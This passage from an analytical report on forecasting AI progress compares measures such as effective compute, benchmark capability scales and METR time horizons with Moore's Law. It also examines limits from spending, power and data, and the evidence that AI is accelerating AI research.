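accuracy = e^(−*hT*).

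When errors are rare, this makes the error rate approximately *hT*. Since *h* falls with the 0.154 power of training compute *F*, taking logarithms gives

ln(1 ÷ error rate) = 0.154 × ln *F* + a constant.

A model that gets 2% of answers wrong would need 90 times the compute to get 1% wrong, and another 90 times, or about 8,000 times in all, to get 0.5% wrong. The left side of the equation rises by the same amount each time compute grows by a given factor, so it is a natural scale for capability.

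Ho and colleagues arrive at the same kind of scale from benchmark data, with the relation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b* that they also used to estimate algorithmic progress. They calculate each model's capability *C* from

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, *a* describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models without using any information about training compute or release dates. Capability nevertheless rose in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so the fitting method did not build that pattern in.

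If effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, ln *F* grows by ln *g*, and capability rises by *k* × ln *g*. With the average *k* of 0.168, tenfold annual growth adds 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39 units a year. The gain is the same in the tenth year, when the laboratory is using ten billion times as much effective compute as at the start.

The GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Dividing the difference of 1.05 by *k* = 0.168 gives 6.25, and e^6.25 is about 520, so GPT-5 needed the equivalent of roughly 500 times GPT-4's effective compute. At 15× a year, that takes 2.3 years, and the models came out about 2.4 years apart. The close match is partly luck, since the highest and lowest *k* from the three Llama families, 0.20 and 0.12, give 1.9 and 3.2 years.

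Progress on such a scale has no percentage growth rate. Ho and colleagues point out that doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every *a* fits the scores equally well, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. They fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an *a* of 1. On WinoGrande, one more unit of capability therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7.

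The growth factor for capability depends on the transformation chosen, and can take almost any value. If capability means e^*C*, the odds on WinoGrande, tenfold annual growth in effective compute raises it 1.47-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead defines capability as e^ECI, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of the same measure. It estimates a gain of about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, so tenfold growth adds 15 points and raises capability about three million-fold. The paper notes that the choice of scale does not affect its conclusions, because capability on a steeper scale has a proportionally smaller effect on research.

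The 6.5 is probably too high because it comes from a regression across many models, which attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute.

The length of task a model can complete also fits this pattern. Ho and colleagues find that a model's time horizon is approximately e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), which explains 85% of the variation. A gain of 0.39 units of *C* then multiplies the time horizon by 4.2. Fogelson and colleagues cite an explanation for why task length grows exponentially. If a task takes *n* independent steps and each fails with probability ε, a model succeeds half the time when *n* is about 0.69 ÷ ε. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the task from 69 steps to 690. But with the scaling exponent of 0.154, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks only 1.43-fold, far less than 4.2-fold. One likely reason for the gap is that real agents can notice and repair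 mistakes, so steps are not independent.

### Measures on which AI is slower than Moore's Law

The table compares several measures of output with Moore's Law by dividing log growth rates. For the error rate, it assumes that effective compute grows 15× a year and that the exponent is 0.154.

| Measure of AI output | Growth factor | Times as fast as Moore's Law |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers and patents, long run | 1.07× | 0.2 |
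| Aggregate State of the Art index | 1.26× to 1.32× | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Reduction in avoidable error | 1.5× | 1.2 |
| Odds of a right answer on WinoGrande | 1.7× | 1.6 |

AI progress is slower than Moore's Law on the first two measures and only a little faster on the others, even though effective compute grows nearly eight times as fast. Moore's Law is a demanding benchmark for AI progress because it tracks transistors per chip, which are an input to computing, and the usefulness of computers did not double every two years either.

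Paper and patent counts are also weak measures of what AI systems can do, because they give the same weight to a breakthrough and a minor variation and depend on how many people are writing. The benchmark index measures capability more directly, but Douglas and Verstyuk collected its data in November 2024, so it misses most of the progress from reasoning models. None of these measures includes speed or price, so a model that matches last year's best score at a tenth of the cost doesn't raise the index.

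Measures with a ceiling can also hide progress that matters. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so the benefit of better models shrinks as success approaches 100%. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and gains from every improvement. Similarly, chess programs keep getting stronger against each other, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger program no longer improves the win rate against people.

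*GATE* converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can automate, which is closer to economic value. More training compute widens the range of tasks AI can do, and the compute for running models determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. *GATE* assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the value of new kinds of work. It also assumes the relationship between compute and automation rather than measuring it.

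Revenue is the most direct measure of what customers think a model is worth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It grew 14× in a year, 7.6 times as fast as Moore's Law, while the company's spending on compute grew only 3.8×. Much of this growth came from new customers and wider use, which can continue even when models stay the same, so revenue probably overstates the growth of capability, and paper counts are about as likely to understate it.

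## Fitting a growth curve directly to capability scores

A forecaster can skip the drivers and fit a single curve to capability scores. The forecaster then doesn't have to weight the drivers, can't count one twice, and captures the effects of causes nobody listed. The curve also tracks capability itself, whereas effective compute is an input. But it doesn't explain the trend, so a forecaster can't use it to predict what would happen if spending stalled. The result also depends heavily on the choice of score. The same models follow an exponential curve on one of the two most widely used scores and a straight line on the other.

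### How METR measures a time horizon

The exponential curve comes from METR, which scores models by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent (a model with tools) then tries each task six times.

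For each model, METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Ge and colleagues, the probability of success is

*p* = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for benchmark scores. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

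The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

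The last step is the same kind of regression as for training compute, with ln *h* in place of the logarithm of compute. It includes only models that set a record when they came out.

### The doubling time

The answer depends on where the line starts. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth factor | Times as fast as Moore's Law |
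|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× | 3.7 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× | 5.6 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 8.2 |

The first row uses older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR rounds its 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Tadepalli's range of four to seven months, or 8× to 3.3× a year, is a reasonable summary. The 89-day figure implies faster growth, but it comes from a few models over a short period, and METR gives no interval for it.

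Changing the task suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to about 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is roughly the fall in the doubling time. The log growth rate rose by 26%. The trend steepened because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Most of the tasks were the same in both suites, so an entirely new set might have changed the result more.

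### What "three times more capable" means

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fits an exponential curve to METR's 80% time horizons for 2019 to 2025, with each model expressed as a multiple of GPT-4, and finds a doubling time of seven months. That is about 3.4 times as fast as Moore's Law, which has a doubling time of 24 months.

The paper's statement that AI becomes over three times more capable each year holds only for the length of the tasks AI can complete. A year of growth at 3.28× raises a two-hour horizon to 6.6 hours. The success rate rises from 80% to 93% on half-hour tasks, from 50% to 77% on two-hour tasks, and from 20% to 45% on eight-hour tasks. With a β of 1, the odds of success on any given task also grow 3.28-fold, but few people mean odds when they say "capable".

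A model's usefulness doesn't grow in proportion to its time horizon either. The Indian Express reports that AI tools made software developers 19% slower in a METR trial published in 2025 and about 20% faster in a follow-up in early 2026. METR's longest measured horizon grew about twelvefold between February 2025 and February 2026.

The paper extends its line to 2030 and forecasts that AI will then be about 200 times as capable as GPT-5. GPT-5's 50% time horizon is 214 minutes on METR's newer suite, and 200 times that is about 710 hours, or four months of full-time work. Reaching that horizon would take four and a half years from GPT-5's release if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 2.7 years, until spring 2028, at the 131-day doubling time since 2023. According to the paper, it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

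### Which errors change the slope

As with training compute, an error that changes every human completion time by the same factor does not change the slope, and much of the criticism of METR's data concerns errors of this kind. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited its human testers mainly from its staff's professional network, paid them by the hour, and had only about three successful attempts at most tasks. Slow or unrepresentative testers would make the horizons wrong, but they would affect the doubling time only if the error differed between short and long tasks.

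His point about leaked answers casts more doubt on the trend. Of the 35 task families he could trace in the largest group, 11 have publicly available solutions. If newer models have learned more of these solutions in training, their horizons are inflated more than those of older models, and the line is too steep.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the human times by treating them as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two testers shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's strongest testers took the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and horizons are growing faster than measured, but testing this would require more data. Human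 times are also scarce for tasks of eight hours or more, the lengths that now matter most. METR had measured only 5 of its 31 such tasks and estimated the rest.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with log time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

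This makes recent progress look faster. The horizon doubled every 174 days between GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes), mostly across the easy stretch. It then doubled every 89 days up to GPT-5 in August 2025, entirely on the harder stretch. The comparison is rough because the upper end of each model's interval is three or four times the lower end.

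### The same progress as a straight line

Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen linearly since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, gaining 14 points a year compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A linear trend has no constant growth factor to compare with Moore's Law.

The ECI and the time horizon still give consistent results for the models. For each of four models, the table lists the score *C* on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the horizon in minutes implied by their formula, e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), the horizon METR measured, and the WinoGrande score the scale implies.

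| Model | Capability | Implied horizon | Measured horizon | Implied WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes | 90% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes | 93% |

From the first model to the last, capability rises by about one unit, the implied horizon grows 48-fold, and the WinoGrande score approaches 100%. The same progress therefore looks linear, exponential or nearly finished, depending on the scale. Frontier capability gains 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which the formula converts to horizon growth of 7.6× a year (5.3× to 12×), or a doubling about every four months. This matches METR's trend since 2023.

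A comparison with Moore's Law needs a scale with a true zero and meaningful units. The horizon is the better choice because it is measured in human working time, which has both. Its growth rate still depends on using human time to measure difficulty, and measuring the same tasks by their number of steps could give a different rate.

Small differences in the fitted rate produce very large differences in the forecast when the scale is exponential. Ho and colleagues extend their straight line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, a forecast they call naive. Their formula converts that into about 1,900 hours of work, or a full working year. The seven-month trend gives only four months of work, and not until 2030.

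A sudden change in a score's growth rate remains visible however the score is smoothly rescaled. If a score starts rising twice as fast on a certain date, any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after that date by the same number, so the second is still twice the first. A rescaling can straighten out gradual curvature, however, so a forecaster who wants to know whether AI progress has accelerated should look for a break in the trend. Epoch AI tested for such a break and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which makes these skills easy to train, and Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up.

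### Testing for an S-curve

Exponential growth that runs into a limit becomes an S-curve. METR sees no evidence of a slowdown and does not fit an S-curve, because its early part looks like an exponential. The curve is *h* = γσ(δ₁*d* + δ₂), where *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Well before the midpoint, this is almost exactly γe^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁*d*). The data then determine the product γe^(δ₂) but not γ and δ₂ separately, so a low ceiling reached soon fits as well as a high one reached later.

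Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR's original study had put it far in the future. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical miss was about 5 minutes instead of 18.

Much of that advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon adds 80 to the average squared error, three times the S-curve's entire error, while a 20% miss on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds less than 0.1. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models. METR's regression uses logarithms, so a 20% miss counts about equally for every model. The S-curve also has an extra parameter to adjust.

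An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, which makes the prediction easy to check. METR's time horizon estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these gives an implied ceiling between three and four hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
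| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The second row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the third from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even the low ends of these two intervals are above the ceiling, so the simple S-curve was wrong within months. METR had also published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, on the old suite, seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues, but the paper did not include that model. Ge and colleagues say, though, that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer their own forecast.

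The second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies a base ability by a reasoning term, and each follows its own S-curve. The fit put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning on 6 June 2026.

They also prove a general result about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Long before its midpoint, each curve grows exponentially and adds its own log growth rate to the total. Well after its midpoint, it adds almost nothing. Three such curves, each with an initial log growth rate of 1, give a total rate of about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then zero. The product keeps growing exponentially only if new curves appear as fast as old ones level off. On this view, METR's straight line reflects a series of breakthroughs, and extending it assumes that more will follow.

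The prediction that follows is a slowdown from the second half of 2026, unless another component arrived.

### The trend in November 2026

By 2026, METR's suite had become too easy to test that prediction well. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy."

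METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

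Internal data that Anthropic shared with METR suggest that progress has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

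If the horizon formula still holds, doubling the slope of a linear score halves the horizon's doubling time, from about four months to two. That is the opposite of the predicted slowdown. However, the result covers one company, and outsiders can't check most of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is also clearer in unreleased models than in public ones, so a forecaster who fits only published scores could miss it.

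### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated each model's horizon from its ECI score. He compared it with the length of real task that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time, using the companies' data on how their own staff use AI. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

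Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He concludes that the benchmark trend badly overstates both current ability and its growth, and that the gap is widening.

Success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve has two unknowns, *h* and β, so the two success rates from each month are enough to solve for both. The calculation below uses the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task lengths.

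| | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.00 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon in October was close to Naam's 12 minutes and had barely grown since March, which supports his claim. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is well within METR's range. The two horizons grew at different rates because β fell. Agents got much better at long tasks but improved far less at finishing short ones reliably. But on METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

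The 80% figures come from extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. The 50% figure for October is more reliable because it falls inside the two-to-four-hour range. But it is only about a seventh of the 16 hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, and the gap is large at either success rate.

One of the three objections Naam's post responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Using the ECI does add uncertainty, because the benchmark side of his ratios is converted from another score. For the 26.7-hour figure, the conversion also goes beyond the range where METR trusts its own measurements. But an error as large as the 2.3-fold one ErnestScribbler found would still leave a 14-fold gap for OpenAI.

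Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's internal work with the best model from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses a benchmark estimate for the same models.

The most serious objection is that some real tasks may be impossible for an agent, for example because they require a permission or a conversation it can't have. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, the overall success rate can never exceed 80%, and the 80% horizon falls to zero. If a tenth are impossible, the model needs 89% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, and would hold it down as models improved, which is the pattern in OpenAI's data. OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks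 that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of launches and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR says a newcomer with little background could do its two-hour tasks in two hours, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the project and the code. A task that takes the researcher two hours might take a newcomer a day, so OpenAI's internal horizons would look longer on METR's scale. Nobody has published a conversion between the two, but a factor of four would cut Naam's 33 to about 8.

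## Projecting the total rate forward

Moore's Law multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by 32 over ten years. At 10× a year, the rounded rate that Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute grows by a factor of ten billion over the same period. The larger number comes from extending a single trend line and rests on the assumption that the growth rate stays constant for the whole decade.

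Errors in the rate also compound. The plausible range for the current total is 7× to 50× a year, so the highest projection is about seven times the lowest after one year and about 350 million times the lowest after ten.

A better method is to project each driver separately, slow its projected growth when the evidence suggests it will hit a limit, and multiply the results.

### Removing one driver at a time

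The table starts from the rates of Genewein and colleagues for chips (1.5×), spending (2.5×) and algorithms (3×).

| Drivers still growing | Growth factor | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11.25× | 32 billion-fold |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5× | 3.4 million-fold |
| Chips only | 1.5× | 58-fold |
| Moore's Law, for comparison | 1.41× | 32-fold |

If spending stops growing, the ten-year total falls by a factor of about 9,500 (2.5¹⁰). If algorithms stall as well, it falls by a further factor of about 59,000 (3¹⁰), and AI then improves about as fast as Moore's Law.

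The middle row is probably too high. If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.6× a year without more compute, the total would be 2.4× a year, or about 6,000-fold over the decade. Growth could also fall below the third row. Price-performance has kept rising even though transistors have barely become cheaper, and designers may run out of other ways to improve chips.

### How long each driver can last

Spending is the driver with the most visible limit. Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million in July 2025, and the cost of frontier runs grows 3.5× a year. At that rate, a single run would cost $1 trillion by the summer of 2031.

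Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the growth in frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in 2026. OpenAI has been growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic 10×, so part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, which moves the combined rate towards 10×. Anthropic can't keep growing 10× a year for long. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would take in $1.6 trillion in the first half of 2028.

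The companies that build the data centres may run short of money sooner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that these five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, lenders or shareholders to keep expanding, so growth would depend more on what investors expect AI to earn.

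Limits on electrical power are harder to overcome by spending more. By January 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to over 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's computing power grew 4.1× a year and its electrical capacity 3.1×, so its computing per watt improved about 1.3× a year. If the world's AI computing grows 2.5× a year with the same efficiency gains, its power demand should grow about 1.9× a year. It would then reach about 240 gigawatts by the start of 2031, nearly 50 times what New York City uses.

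A single site would reach its limits earlier. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. The computing power of the largest site has been growing 3.3× a year, which means its electricity demand has been growing about 2.5× a year. If this continued, the largest site would need over 40 gigawatts by 2030, four times what all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026.

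The largest site also limits the size of a training run. Suppose a developer used all of New Carlisle at a third of peak speed for nine months, about the longest run that makes economic sense. The run would use 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 11 times as much as Grok 4. Training compute growing 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, just under half of that amount. If New Carlisle represents the largest site at that date, training runs on this trend would reach the limit set by the largest site around 2028. From then on, runs at one site could grow only 3.3× a year, and effective compute about 10× instead of 15×. Developers could avoid this limit by spreading a run across several sites.

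Chip supply sets a lower ceiling if developers can't keep increasing their share of it. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, so if runs grew only as fast as supply, the total would fall to 7.5× a year. Lower chip prices could offset some of this. Manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of the price of a leading chip, so a seller that gave up its entire margin could cut the price to about a quarter of its current level. This one-time cut would equal only about three and a half years of progress at 1.49× a year.

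Data could become a limit even with unlimited compute. In the scaling law used earlier to separate data from compute, one part of the avoidable loss shrinks with model size and another with the amount of data. When a developer balances model size and data, the data part is α ÷ (α + β) of the avoidable loss. With the values used earlier, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is 0.34 ÷ 0.62, or 55%. If the supply of useful data stopped growing today, larger models alone could not bring the avoidable loss below 55% of its current value. With enough data, compute growing 5× a year would reach that level in under two and a half years.

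Genewein and colleagues accept that models are growing faster than the supply of new human text, and cite an estimate that the text could run out this decade. They doubt that this will stop progress. Training a model repeatedly on its own raw output can make it worse, but a developer can use extra compute to improve the output before training on it. Simulations can also produce new data. These methods use more compute to make up for the shortage of data, and they work best in fields where a program can check the answers.

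Algorithmic progress has held up well so far. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pre-training loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. But laboratories have supported this progress by hiring. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3× a year, which would multiply it about 4,000-fold over another ten years. Researchers have also used up some easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Once hiring slows, algorithmic progress will probably slow too, unless AI does more of the research.

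Companies or governments could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Past growth rates can't show how likely such a slowdown is, so it belongs in a separate scenario.

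### A projection in stages

The projection below assigns dates to these limits. Compute per run grows at its current rate for two years, then at the rate of chip supply for three years, and after that only as fast as chips improve. Algorithms improve 3× a year when compute grows 5× a year, and 1.6× a year when compute doesn't grow. Between those points, their growth rate changes in proportion to the log growth rate of compute.

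| Years | Compute per run | Algorithms | Total per year | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2028 | 5× | 3× | 15× | 225-fold |
| 2029 to 2031 | 2.5× | 2.3× | 5.75× | 190-fold |
| 2032 to 2036 | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.85× | 188-fold |

Effective compute grows about 8 million-fold over the ten years, compared with 580 billion-fold at a constant 15× a year. Growth averages 4.9× a year. On a log scale, that is 4.6 times as fast as Moore's Law, and more than half of the growth comes in the first four years.

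The dates are guesses, and each year that moves from the slowest stage to the fastest multiplies the final total by 5.3. A forecaster should therefore publish the stages and their dates along with the total, so readers can substitute their own.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Every limit so far has lowered the total rate. The drivers can also strengthen each other, because better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

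The best evidence that this has begun is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

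METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but was very uncertain, and thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

The doubling may be overstated, because the benchmark index behind it favours tasks that are easy to check, and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against it. But an earlier estimate of 1.7 times rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement on these points.

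Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the research itself. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. With this report's rates, the total log rate is 1.61 for compute plus 1.10 for algorithms, or 2.71. Doubling it to 5.42 while compute stays at 1.61 leaves 3.81 for algorithms, about 3.5 times their old rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.
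2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments each have a weight of one half, speeding up algorithms by a given factor takes the square of that factor in labour. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times to account for this.

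The result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are uncertain, and Cotra's would change a lot with a different weight on experiments. The third step matters most for a forecast, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help researchers more every year just to keep progress at its new speed. A forecaster therefore can't assume that one measured doubling will last.

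Doubling the log rate turns 15× a year into 225×. If that pace lasted for two years across the frontier, and the later stages of the projection stayed the same, the ten-year total would rise from 8 million-fold to about 1.8 billion-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this process could sustain itself without more people or compute only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Its rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which is too low, though the feedback was getting stronger. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point makes researchers about 3.3 times as productive each year, while 15% would make them about 7 times as productive.

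### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli reaches a less definite answer with the model described earlier, which separates efficiency (research work per unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed, and progress follows

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β),

where *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research output, δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if *R* grows fast enough to outrun β.

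Efficiency alone can't achieve that. AI would become extremely cheap at some tasks while people remained the bottleneck on the others. Capability alone also fails, because the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks, with no increase in the amount of AI labour. Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions, both of which have to hold:

- efficiency: *g*ᵥ ÷ *g*ᵣ > 1
- capability: *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ ÷ ((1 − σ) × *g*ᵣ) > 1

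All growth rates here are log rates. Efficiency (*g*ᵥ) grows at 0.92 a year and research staff (*g*ᵣ) at 0.86, so the first ratio, *g*ᵥ/*g*ᵣ, is 1.07. This means that when cumulative research doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain progress.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which doubles every 131 days (*g*ₕ = 1.93), and attributes a share *s* = 0.46 of that growth to software. The constant *k* = 1.31, which comes from human completion times on 96 METR tasks, describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. It implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. With σ = 0.61 for how easily one research task substitutes for another, the second ratio is about 3.5.

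Both conditions hold at these central values, but the efficiency condition holds only narrowly. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He says the 49% is not a probability, because the input ranges describe the published evidence, which is poor.

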